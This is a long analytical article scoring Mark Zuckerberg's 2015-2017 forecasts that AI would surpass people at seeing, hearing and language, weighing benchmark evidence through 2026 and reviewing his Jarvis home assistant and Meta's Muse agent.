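# Mark Zuckerberg's 2016–2017 AI forecasts and his dismissal of AI doom, in hindsight

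## What Zuckerberg forecast in 2016 and how to score it

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook (Meta since 2021), made three public statements about artificial intelligence in 2016 and 2017 that people still compare with later events. On 27 April 2016, he told investors that computers might become better than people at seeing, hearing and language within five to ten years. On 19 December 2016, he published a note about Jarvis, an assistant he programmed to run his house, which Fortune (2016) covered the same day. In July 2017, he said that talk of AI "doomsday scenarios" was "pretty irresponsible", and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, publicly rebuked him. Metz reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) that the fight over the future of AI had spread across the tech industry by June 2018.

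Facebook's work on AI was fairly new at the time. Kahn reported in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (2020) that the company had long avoided research that wasn't tied to a product, and its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, called the 2013 decision to open an AI lab a big change. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of deep learning, took charge of the lab. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks (programs made of simple connected units) on large amounts of data, is behind most of the AI progress of the 2010s and 2020s. In his announcement of 9 December 2013, reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), LeCun promised "major advances" in AI. Kahn writes that he set up the lab to create human-like intelligence.

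The company's own needs were more practical. Facebook wrote in November 2015 that the data it had to consider for each user's News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, was growing by about 50 percent a year, and it wanted software that could sort it. The software needed some understanding of what a photograph shows or what a post is about, so image recognition and language understanding came first. Schroepfer continued to judge the lab by its effect on products, though he was more patient with it than with a product team. By 2018 Facebook counted labs in eight cities. By November 2025 LeCun was in early talks to fund a start-up, and former employees had told Fortune (2025) that the lab was "dying a slow death".

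### What he said, and in which version

Zuckerberg made the forecast on an earnings call, in answer to an analyst's question about products. According to Facebook's *Q1 FY2016 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), Ben Gaither of the brokerage Robert W. Baird asked about the "more nascent initiatives" in which Facebook was applying machine learning, and where users might notice the results over the next few years. Zuckerberg said Facebook aimed to build services with "better perception than people". By perception he meant the basic senses, among which he counted language as well as seeing and hearing. "I think it's possible", he said, to get "in the next five to 10 years" to "computer systems that are better than people at each of those things". He added, "That doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better". The rest of his answer was about uses, such as suggesting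 photos to share, filtering spam and choosing posts for the News Feed.

He had been making similar remarks for almost a year. In a public question-and-answer session in June 2015, he said Facebook's goal was to build AI systems "better than humans at our primary senses: vision, listening, etc.", according to TechRadar's *Facebook's Zuck thinks we'll send emotions to each other telepathically*. In November 2015 he told Fast Company that "one of our goals for the next five to 10 years" was to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", which he listed as "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". He set aside taste and smell with a joke, according to Business Insider India's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015). On 12 April 2016, two weeks before the earnings call, he told Facebook's developer conference that the goal was to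 "build systems that are better than people in perception", as Vanian reported in *Facebook's CEO Talks About A Virtual And Augmented Future* (2016).

Of these four versions, only the one in Fast Company includes general cognition. This is a large addition because cognition is not a sense, and a machine that beats people at it in general would be doing what Zuckerberg ruled out in April 2016. He may have spoken loosely to the magazine or changed his mind later. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) reports that he told an audience at a phone-industry congress in February 2016 that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", which suggests that he meant the April caveat seriously.

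The verdict on Zuckerberg's forecast depends heavily on which version is scored. If the November 2015 wording is read as a prediction, it required AI to pass people in general cognition by November 2025, and it would be hard to argue that this happened. That failure does not count against the April 2016 version, because Zuckerberg excluded general cognition in advance. He may well do better on that version's narrower claim about three abilities.

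The *Mark Zuckerberg* page on Boys Who Cried AI, a site that records AI predictions, gets this wrong. It lists his prediction as closed and incorrect on the grounds that systems match or exceed people on narrow tests but not across vision, hearing, language and general cognition as a whole, with general cognition in particular still open. The page dates the sentence it quotes to 2016 and credits it to the Jarvis note, but the sentence comes from a Fast Company interview that was out by November 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Recommended from Around the Web (Week ending November 21, 2015)* pointed to the interview and listed the same four abilities. The page therefore treats a 2015 company goal as a 2016 prediction, and marks it incorrect mainly because of general cognition, the one ability Zuckerberg left out when he spoke to investors.

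Within days of the call, reporters made the forecast sound firmer than it was. The BigDATAwire headline, *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says*, omits "possible", and the article opens with the claim that AI "will match and exceed" human abilities in computer vision and speech recognition. CIO's article, *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years*, changed "I think it's possible" to "expects". Both articles included the caveat about thinking.

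### The choices a scorer has to make

Even with the right sentence in hand, a good deal is left to decide. Anyone can score a weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance, by counting how often it rains on such days. "I think it's possible" has no number in it. A person who calls something possible may give it one chance in ten or nine in ten, and if it never happens he was not exactly wrong. Taken literally, then, the forecast is almost impossible to refute and earns little credit if it comes true. That seems too lenient for a chief executive telling investors where the money is going. Zuckerberg also dropped the hedge by the end of the same answer, where he said that "human-level perception" was "going to yield better experiences". It is fairer to read him as thinking the thing more likely than not, and to remember that he never quite said so. (Human-level is also a lower bar than better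 than people.)

It is not entirely clear whose computers count. When Zuckerberg used the phrase "one of our goals" in November 2015, he was talking about Facebook, so a success at Google or Microsoft would not fulfil that goal. When he used the phrase "we have computer systems" in April 2016, he could have meant Facebook or the world at large. The press read it in the broader sense, which is more natural for a claim about what is possible.

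Zuckerberg said "each of those things", so the forecast requires seeing, hearing and language together, and two out of three would be a miss. It still makes sense to report the three separately, because they have progressed at different speeds and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Language is harder to score because it can be defined broadly or narrowly. In June 2015 he had described the work on listening and language as turning speech into text, translating between any two languages and answering "any natural language question you ask". A machine that could answer any question would be hard to describe as not thinking, so on that broad definition the forecast is in tension with its caveat about thinking. That tension disappears if language means only transcription and translation.

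Judging whether AI is "better than people" requires a test and a group of people to compare it with. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score and compare systems. They compare a system's score with a human baseline, the score that people obtain on the same benchmark, which depends on who those people were and how the researchers tested them. Scores can differ more between an average adult, a practised amateur and a professional than between one generation of machines and the next. A system that beats people on a benchmark may still do worse than they do outside it, where there is bad light, background noise or objects that the test didn't include. Zuckerberg didn't specify the test, the people or the conditions, but he was thinking of ordinary photographs, videos and posts on Facebook, which is a reason to judge his forecast under everyday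 conditions rather than laboratory ones.

The forecast window, five to ten years from 27 April 2016, ran from April 2021 to April 2026, the same span that BigDATAwire worked out at the time. Only systems that existed by April 2026 can count in Zuckerberg's favor, though they may be tested later. If five years is a real lower limit, a machine that reached the predicted level in 2018 counts against the forecast, since progress was faster than he thought. Most people would read "in the next five to 10 years" as a loose deadline and forgive him for being early. But the forecast should get no credit where the predicted result had already happened, as it had on one well-known benchmark.

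### A worked example: ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category was not among the five a system named. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when deep learning took over, and to 6.7% in 2014.

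A network called ResNet won in 2015. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the winning error of 3.57%, which came from an ensemble, meaning several networks whose answers were combined. The figure is reliable because it was measured on the contest's own test set of 100,000 images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already reported 4.94% in February 2015, so ResNet was not the first to get below the usual human figure of 5.1%, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits it with that.

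The human figure is weaker than it looks because it is one person's score. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers relied on expert annotators who had learned to recognise a large share of the 1,000 categories. The first, A1, mislabelled 5.1% of about 1,500 test images, while GoogLeNet, the best system of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reports that A1 practised on the contest's validation images and used a special interface that showed 13 example pictures beside each category's name. Even so, many human errors came from not realising that a category existed or from failing to tell similar ones apart, such as the 120 kinds of dog. These still count as errors, but they reflect memory and knowledge of animals more than eyesight.

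A1's score also has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way, because the sample was only 1,500 images. The 4.94% of February 2015 is therefore effectively tied with A1, while ResNet's 3.57% is clearly better. A second annotator, A2, did much worse, getting 12.0% of 258 images wrong. The organisers also estimated the error rate of an "optimistic" human by counting an image as correct if either A1 or A2 had it right. That rate was 2.4% on the 204 images both had labelled, which is lower than ResNet's.

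Later research checked the official labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40% of the images, people chose another label at least as often as the official one. Allowing five guesses partly offsets this problem, but when error rates are two or three percent, a contest may be measuring agreement with the official labels as much as the ability to recognize images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) corrected labels, accepted any valid answer and compared two newer models with the best human labeller from an earlier study. The models were more accurate over all categories combined, but the human was slightly more accurate on objects, whose category boundaries are less ambiguous to people than those between species.

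The date at which machines passed people on ImageNet thus moves by years with the choice of human:

| Human baseline | Human result | System ahead of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A2, 258 images | 12.0% error | GoogLeNet, 5.8% on the same images | 2014 |
| Annotator A1, about 1,500 images | 5.1% error | ResNet, 3.57% on the full test set | 2015 |
| "Optimistic" human, 204 images | 2.4% error | SENet, the 2017 winner, 2.25% on the full test set | 2017 |
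| Best labeller, corrected labels, all categories | 97.4% correct | Both newer models | By 2022 |
| The same labeller, objects only | Slightly ahead of the models | Neither model | Not by 2022 |

The third row is the least reliable because its 2.4% error rate represents five mistakes on 204 images. The sample was also easier than the full test set, since GoogLeNet's error rate on it was only 4.9%.

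On the most common reading, in the second row, machines had beaten a person at seeing before Zuckerberg said that they might, so he can hardly have meant that. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and its network still failed on 49% of the pictures of letter openers. In November 2015 the Fast Company feature *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Bold Plan For The Future Of Facebook* described a researcher in LeCun's lab pointing a webcam at a remote control and then at a computer mouse. His software identified both as turtles. Zuckerberg himself told investors, on the call where he made the forecast, that "today our systems can't actually understand what the content means". What he had in mind is probably closer to his description from June 2015, of systems that recognise everything in an image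 or a video, including people, objects and scenes, and understand the context. ImageNet, which has one official label for each still picture, tests only a small part of that.

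## Whether AI sees, hears and understands language better than people

By 27 April 2026, when the forecast window closed, machines were better than most people at everyday uses of language and could transcribe speech about as well as a good listener, but they had not passed people at seeing. The forecast required all three, so on a strict reading it failed. The shortfall in vision was unexpected, because machines had already famously beaten people on ImageNet when Zuckerberg made the forecast.

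### Seeing

In November 2016, Facebook's *New experiences with AI* described software that could outline and label the objects in a photograph and write captions for blind users. It could not work out that a sausage pizza isn't vegetarian, because that requires knowing that sausage is meat. Ten years later, such questions are easy for large language models (LLMs), deep-learning systems that learn from vast amounts of text and often from images and sound. LLMs have more trouble with pictures that require very little knowledge to understand.

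*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence from before the deadline. It collected 388 picture puzzles of the kind found in textbooks for children under 12. The puzzles involve following a line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes, counting stacked blocks or continuing a pattern. The researchers excluded pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1% right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, got 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%.

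The comparison with children, which gives the benchmark its name, is weaker. Eighty pupils from a single school, twenty each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, tried only 20 of the puzzles. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, while Gemini beat the three-year-olds and trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. Each puzzle was worth five points, so Gemini's "age" is only approximate, but the adult result is enough for a verdict. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports a more everyday test from about the same time. On ClockBench, which tests reading analog clocks, GPT-5.4 was right 50.6% of the time and people about 90%.

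Chen and colleagues think a system that passes medical exams fails at this because it reasons in words, so it can use only as much of a picture as words can describe. Words capture most of a chart or a page of text but miss much of a winding line. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to colored bins. Gemini described the cup's line as it went left, curved down and ran along the bottom, but then switched to another line at a crossing and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. Even a solver who takes the right branch 95% of the time will reach the right end of a line with ten crossings only about 60% of the time.

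The language explanation is probably incomplete. The method in *ResVision* (2026) changes how models resize a picture and inspect its details. It raised average BabyVision accuracy across four models from 42% to 78% on fine differences and from 64% to 90% on patterns. Much of what looked like bad reasoning about shapes was therefore a failure to capture the details. But accuracy at following lines rose only from 40% to 51%, which is roughly what the language explanation would predict.

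In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a test around the same suspicion. They generated random shapes, positions and curves that no short description can capture, then used an image generator to turn these into realistic scenes, such as ropes on driftwood or fields seen from the air. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 pictures. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the deadline, got 3.5%. The image generator could have spoiled some of the answers, but probably not many, since people scored so high. Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, did better by writing and running their own image-processing code, but the best reached only 50.6%.

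Models improved fast in the months after the deadline. On BabyVision, LLM Stats listed the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% by June 2026, and NVIDIA reports 85.7% for the later Kimi K3 when it can run Python code. K3's score closes about four-fifths of the gap between Gemini's January score and the adults', though Gemini didn't have the Python tool.

The broadest comparison is *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026), which tested six leading models on 55 benchmarks and compared the results with published human scores where these existed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score in every row below except video, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led.

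| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions with images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Video understanding | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
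| General visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human scores come from different benchmarks and different groups of people, so the gaps in different rows can be compared only roughly, but their order is still informative. Models do best where the picture just presents a question that knowledge or calculation can answer. They struggle with some expert tasks as well as childish ones. In pathology, GPT-6 Astra can find the cell nuclei in a tissue image but often can't tell which type they are, because the types differ in fine visual detail.

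Even these figures depend on how researchers choose their questions. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three tries at each of 2,876 questions, and it solved 65.6% of them. On counting it solved 27.5%, against the 82.7 in the table. The difference is largely due to selection, because Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often a model would go wrong on ordinary photographs. Rasheed and colleagues also favored benchmarks that were still difficult for models, so their table probably somewhat understates models' ability too.

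The forecast about seeing was wrong by a wide margin in April 2026, but closer to being right by December. By then, machines could read text and charts in pictures at least as well as people, but they were still worse at counting, following lines and recognizing what is in a scene, which are nearer to what most people mean by seeing.

### Hearing

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a 100-word passage has three wrong words, one missing word and one extra word, its error rate is 5%. The measure counts all words equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate by the same amount as leaving out "the".

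Machines matched people on one version of this test six months after the forecast. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had an error rate of 5.8% on recorded telephone calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, who talk more loosely, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

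IBM doubted Microsoft's figures for human error. Saon and colleagues measured it again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and got error rates of 5.1% for calls between strangers and 6.8% for calls between friends and relatives. IBM's own system made more errors on both, at 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on the strangers' calls in August 2017. But the company's announcement of parity had depended heavily on its transcribers, since a careful listener made about 40% fewer errors than they did on the harder calls between friends and relatives.

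Telephone recordings are also a narrow test, since each speaker has a separate channel and there is little background noise. Patman and Chodroff ran a harder test in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024). They played English sentences to native British listeners and to several recognition systems, adding either a steady hiss or pub noise, and some of the speakers wore face masks. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it roughly matched them. Pub noise is the condition most like daily life, because much of it is other people talking. Matching the listeners there is a strong result for a machine, since people are good at picking one voice out of many.

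Hearing involves understanding music and other sounds as well as speech. MMAU, a benchmark from 2024, asks questions about some 10,000 clips of all three, such as what is happening in a recording or which instrument is playing. When the benchmark came out, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 53% correctly, and people about 82%. Those scores are too old to show how AI compared with people in 2026, but they do show that a system can transcribe speech well without being as good at the rest of hearing.

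If hearing means transcribing clear or moderately noisy English speech, the forecast came true within its time frame and was still true in December 2026. Zuckerberg had described the work on listening mainly as transcription, so he deserves most of the credit for this part of the forecast. Whether AI hears better than people in the full sense of the word is still unsettled.

### Language

Zuckerberg's forecast was most accurate for language, though language isn't a sense like the other items on his list. The state of the art in 2016 was modest. In November, Facebook reported that its researchers had just built a system that could solve all 20 of a set of simple reasoning tasks, up from 19 a few months earlier. The tasks used neatly structured information, and the company said that picking relevant facts out of an ordinary Wikipedia article was still at an early stage.

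The most direct comparison of people and machines in conversation is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Students and paid online participants served as judges. Each chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges who were only guessing would pick the machine about half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

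The 73% score is hard to interpret as a measure of language ability. Judges found GPT-4.5 more convincingly human than the actual humans, which is an unusual sense of "better than people". It scored only 36% without the persona, so part of the result came from acting. Five minutes of small talk also doesn't test whether a system has understood a contract or a novel. The study does show that by early 2025 ordinary readers couldn't identify a machine by its command of the language, a claim that would have been remarkable in 2016.

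The best people have stayed ahead of AI longer at translation, one of the tasks Zuckerberg named in 2015. In 2018, Microsoft said its system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. But *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) found that professional translators still preferred the human version when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. Literature is harder for AI than news. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, first released in 2024) found that published human translations consistently beat LLM translations, which were more literal and less varied.

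Hardly anyone can translate a novel well, though, or translate between dozens of languages at all. Machines were far better at translation than a typical person long before April 2026. They also translate on a scale that no group of human translators could match. Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported that over half a billion people watch AI-translated videos each week on Facebook, and as many on Instagram. These figures measure demand, not quality, but few people would keep watching if the translations were bad. The forecast about language was right by the deadline for nearly everything except the work of the best professionals.

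### The forecast about the News Feed

Zuckerberg made another prediction in the same April 2016 answer that has had less attention but is easier to check. According to Facebook, he said the News Feed relied on basic signals, such as who a user's friends were and which pages the user had liked, because the company's systems couldn't understand a photo, a video or a linked article. He thought the systems would be able to do this "in a five or 10-year period", and that the feed could then pick out interesting posts from people and pages the user had no connection with.

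When Zuckerberg spoke, Facebook already had captions for blind users and face recognition that suggested whom to share a photo with. By November 2016, a system called Lumos let teams across the company use image recognition without special training, and it had helped them find posts that broke the rules. All of this was labeling, which is some way short of understanding what a post is about.

On 29 April 2026, two days after the ten years were up, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's recommendations had so far been based on "statistical patterns" in which kinds of people engage with which content. With the new models, he said, the company was "going to be able to" develop an understanding of what each piece of content is about, "for the first time in Meta's history". He was still using the future tense, so by his own account what he had predicted hadn't quite happened when the deadline passed.

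Three months later, this had happened on Instagram. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that an LLM now processed every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short videos, and analyzed each for topic, tone and other qualities. Meta had reached this point "earlier this year", which could be before or after 27 April. It was still working to include more of Facebook, the service the forecast was about.

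This was a good forecast by a reasonable standard, though a strict scorer would call it a near miss. Zuckerberg predicted that his company would gain a specific ability it lacked within five to ten years, and it was putting that ability into use as the tenth year ended. He had more control over this outcome than over the progress of AI in general, since he could pay people to bring it about. It is less clear whether the feed is now "much better", as he also promised. Meta reported that people spent more time on Instagram, but it changed many parts of the ranking system at once, and time spent is a poor measure of whether people think the time was well spent.

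### Whether computers became "generally better"

Zuckerberg's caveat that computers with better perception wouldn't be thinking or "generally better" is logically sound, because a machine could see perfectly and understand nothing. But he expected machines to overtake people at perception while reasoning stayed out of reach, and by late 2026 nearly the reverse was true.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the change in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 6 October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. It had also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. These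 results came after the forecast window closed, so they don't make the caveat wrong for April 2026, but they show that it soon stopped being true, at least in mathematics.

Read literally, the caveat still holds in December. "Generally better" ought to mean better at all kinds of tasks, and a model that proves theorems but miscounts objects in a photograph doesn't meet that standard. The part about thinking is harder to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Refusing to call this thinking would require a narrower definition than most people had in mind in 2016.

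The way GPT-6 Astra plays these games also fits what happened with vision. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its moves. That works very well for a game whose state can be written in a few symbols, but much less well for something like a tangled rope, which is hard to describe that way.

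## Jarvis, the home assistant Zuckerberg built in 2016

While Zuckerberg was giving investors ten-year forecasts about AI, he was also using his spare time to find out what it could already do. Fortune (2016) reported on 4 January that his challenge for the year was to build "a simple AI" to run his home and help him with his work. He compared it to Jarvis, the digital butler in the *Iron Man* films. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 resolution* (2016) reproduces his full post. He wanted to control music, lights and temperature by voice, let friends in by face recognition, and get a warning if anything in his baby daughter Max's room needed his attention. At work, he wanted Jarvis to help him look at data in virtual reality.

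He described the result in December in a note, *Building Jarvis* (2016), which the design magazine Dwell reprinted as *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*. He wrote that his goal had been to learn where AI was "further along than people realize" and where it was "still a long ways off". The house was largely working, but he didn't mention virtual reality again.

Zuckerberg estimated that Jarvis took him about 100 hours, and another account from the time gives 100 to 150. Both are probably loose estimates, because he also wrote that his other challenge for 2016, running 365 miles, took longer. Covering that distance in 100 hours is walking pace, though he may have run further than he planned. He built Jarvis by combining existing AI rather than inventing any, and he could use Facebook's own software for recognizing faces and speech, an advantage few hobbyists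 had.

### How Jarvis worked

Zuckerberg first had to connect the systems in his house, which had little to do with AI. He had a Crestron system that controlled the lights, thermostat and doors; Sonos speakers that played music from Spotify; a Samsung television; and a Nest camera to watch Max. These products had no common interface, and for some of them he had to work out for himself which commands the device would accept from another program before he could even switch on a lamp from his computer. Many appliances weren't connected to anything. An internet-connected power switch can turn a toaster on, but he had trouble finding a toaster that let him push the bread down while the power was off, and ended up using one from the 1950s.

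He could give Jarvis orders by typing to a bot on Messenger, Facebook's chat service, or by speaking to an app on his phone that listened continuously and turned his speech into text. Jarvis then searched the text for keywords such as "bedroom", "lights" and "on". He soon had to teach it synonyms, such as "family room" and "living room".

If Zuckerberg told his phone to turn the AC up in "my office", the app converted the sound into text, and Jarvis picked out the appliance, the change and the room. "My office" meant a different room when his wife, Priscilla Chan, said it, so Jarvis had to know who was speaking and look up that person's office before it could send the right command to the Crestron system. Zuckerberg admitted that this request "caused some issues". He didn't mention that "up" could also be misread. Turning the air conditioning up means turning the temperature down, so a program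 that took "up" to mean a higher temperature setting would make the room warmer.

When a user didn't name a room, Jarvis needed the user's location. Without it, Jarvis might play music in Max's room during her nap. Cameras could help by showing where people were.

The front door had several cameras, because the software couldn't recognize anyone from behind. One program checked whether there was a face in view, and a second worked out whose it was. Jarvis then checked a list of people Zuckerberg was expecting, and if the visitor was on it, opened the door and told Zuckerberg. The list was a sensible precaution, because if the software mistook a stranger for one of his friends, the door would stay shut unless that friend was due.

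Music was harder to handle with keywords. "Play someone like you" is a request for a particular Adele song, "play someone like adele" for other artists, and "play some adele" for a selection of her best songs. Jarvis learned such differences from feedback, and it tracked Zuckerberg's and Chan's tastes separately. Zuckerberg mostly just asked for "some music" and corrected Jarvis if the mood was wrong. This suited the technology of 2016 well because a badly chosen song did no harm, whereas a mistake at the front door could let in a burglar.

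### His conclusions about AI

Zuckerberg repeated his April forecast in the note, with some changes. He now said that AI would become "more accurate than people" at language and all the senses, listing vision, hearing and touch, within five to ten years. He dropped the "I think it's possible" of the earnings call and said that the year had made him more confident, which is good evidence that he had meant the forecast as a real prediction all along. He left out general cognition, which he had included a year earlier, but he added touch, which makes this version harder to fulfill than the one he gave investors.

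He was less impressed with speech. "No AI system is good enough to understand conversational speech just yet", he wrote, although Microsoft had reported two months earlier that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. He was right if "understand" means more than transcribe. He explained that recognizing speech depends partly on predicting the next word, which is easier with commands than with conversation. Systems were also narrower than they looked. One trained on people talking to a search engine did worse on people talking to each other, and one built for a phone at close range differed from one that had to hear across a room. He took this to mean that general systems were further off than they seemed. By 2025 a large language model could chat well enough for people to mistake it for a person, so the limit he described had disappeared within his own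 ten-year window.

He claimed more broadly that everything he had used, from face recognition to language, consisted of "variants of the same fundamental pattern recognition techniques". Engineers could teach a computer to recognize something by showing it many examples, but they didn't know how to make it apply an idea from one field in another. He wrote that even with 1,000 more hours, he probably couldn't build a system that could "learn completely new skills on its own" unless he made "some fundamental breakthrough".

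This was surely correct about what one man could do in 1,000 hours, but it held up less well as a description of the field. LLMs also learn from examples, on a vastly larger scale, so "pattern recognition" still fairly describes how their training begins. But they do apply ideas from one field to another. The clearest case is programming, which took up so much of Zuckerberg's year. An agent can write the code for a task that nobody programmed it to do.

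METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability by how long the same work takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the paper public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A single job of 100 hours, the length of the whole Jarvis project, would still have been almost two doublings away. But Jarvis was a collection of small jobs, and connecting one more speaker or thermostat would have been well within reach of a 2026 agent, apart from any physical installation.

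The trend in these figures is more certain than the figures themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

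Agents are also weaker at tasks where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of Jarvis's tasks were of the easier kind, since a program can tell whether the lights came on.

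It is debatable whether writing a program for a new task counts as learning a skill, since the model's developer trained it beforehand and the agent may keep nothing from the job except the code. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games is closer to what Zuckerberg probably had in mind. But the distinction hardly matters for his practical purpose, which was to have an assistant he didn't have to teach each task by hand. By 2026 he could have one for most computer tasks.

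Zuckerberg concluded that "AI is both closer and farther off than we imagine", which is too vague to be easily proved wrong. His examples were more specific. He thought driving cars, curing diseases, discovering planets and "understanding media" were closer than most people expected, while "real intelligence" was still a puzzle. In August 2026 he still described curing diseases as a future achievement, though he expected it much sooner than he once had. By then AI had begun to prove famous conjectures. At least one thing he had considered close, curing diseases, has therefore taken longer than some of what he had considered far off.

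### Muse, Meta's agent for everyone

Zuckerberg wrote in 2016 that he might turn Jarvis into a product. He considered publishing the code, but it was too tied to his own house. On 8 September 2026 his company launched a personal agent for the general public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software that runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it uses a browser to fill out forms, book travel and shop, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything.

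Zuckerberg found that he texted Jarvis more than he spoke to it, mostly because texting disturbed the people around him less, and he predicted that AI products would need private messaging as well as voice. He had an obvious interest in this prediction. SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg's Jarvis AI comes a long way* (2016) remarked that his praise of Messenger sounded like an advertisement and probably was one. But the prediction was a good one, since people talk to Muse mainly by text, in a chat that Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares to a text thread.

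Early reviewers had very different experiences with Muse. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that it failed to complete any of three errands: reordering toilet paper on Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and booking a table through Resy. The reviewers had to share a password through a secure link and connect Gmail and the calendar separately, and then the checkout failed. They didn't blame Muse's reasoning. Ordering the toilet paper directly on Amazon took them under 30 seconds.

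Three errands are too few to give a failure rate. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would fail all three about one time in sixteen, and the payment system may have caused all three failures here. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, gave Muse mostly search tasks and got much better results. He asked it to search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. Its first list included items in bad condition or of the wrong kind, but after he explained what he wanted, it "worked perfectly" and saved him half an hour a night. It also found an important email he had missed.

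The most enthusiastic review in The Week's roundup, *Muse* (2026), is by Eli Tan of The New York Times, who called Muse "the most useful AI app I have ever used". It ordered his groceries and phoned his dental insurer, answering a security question and waiting on hold before passing him the call. It is unclear how much credit the software deserves for such calls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, wrote that contractors had quietly placed some of Muse's calls and that Meta staff had raised privacy concerns. Meta later withdrew the feature, according to Landes in *Meta's Muse AI Used Human Contractors for Calls*.

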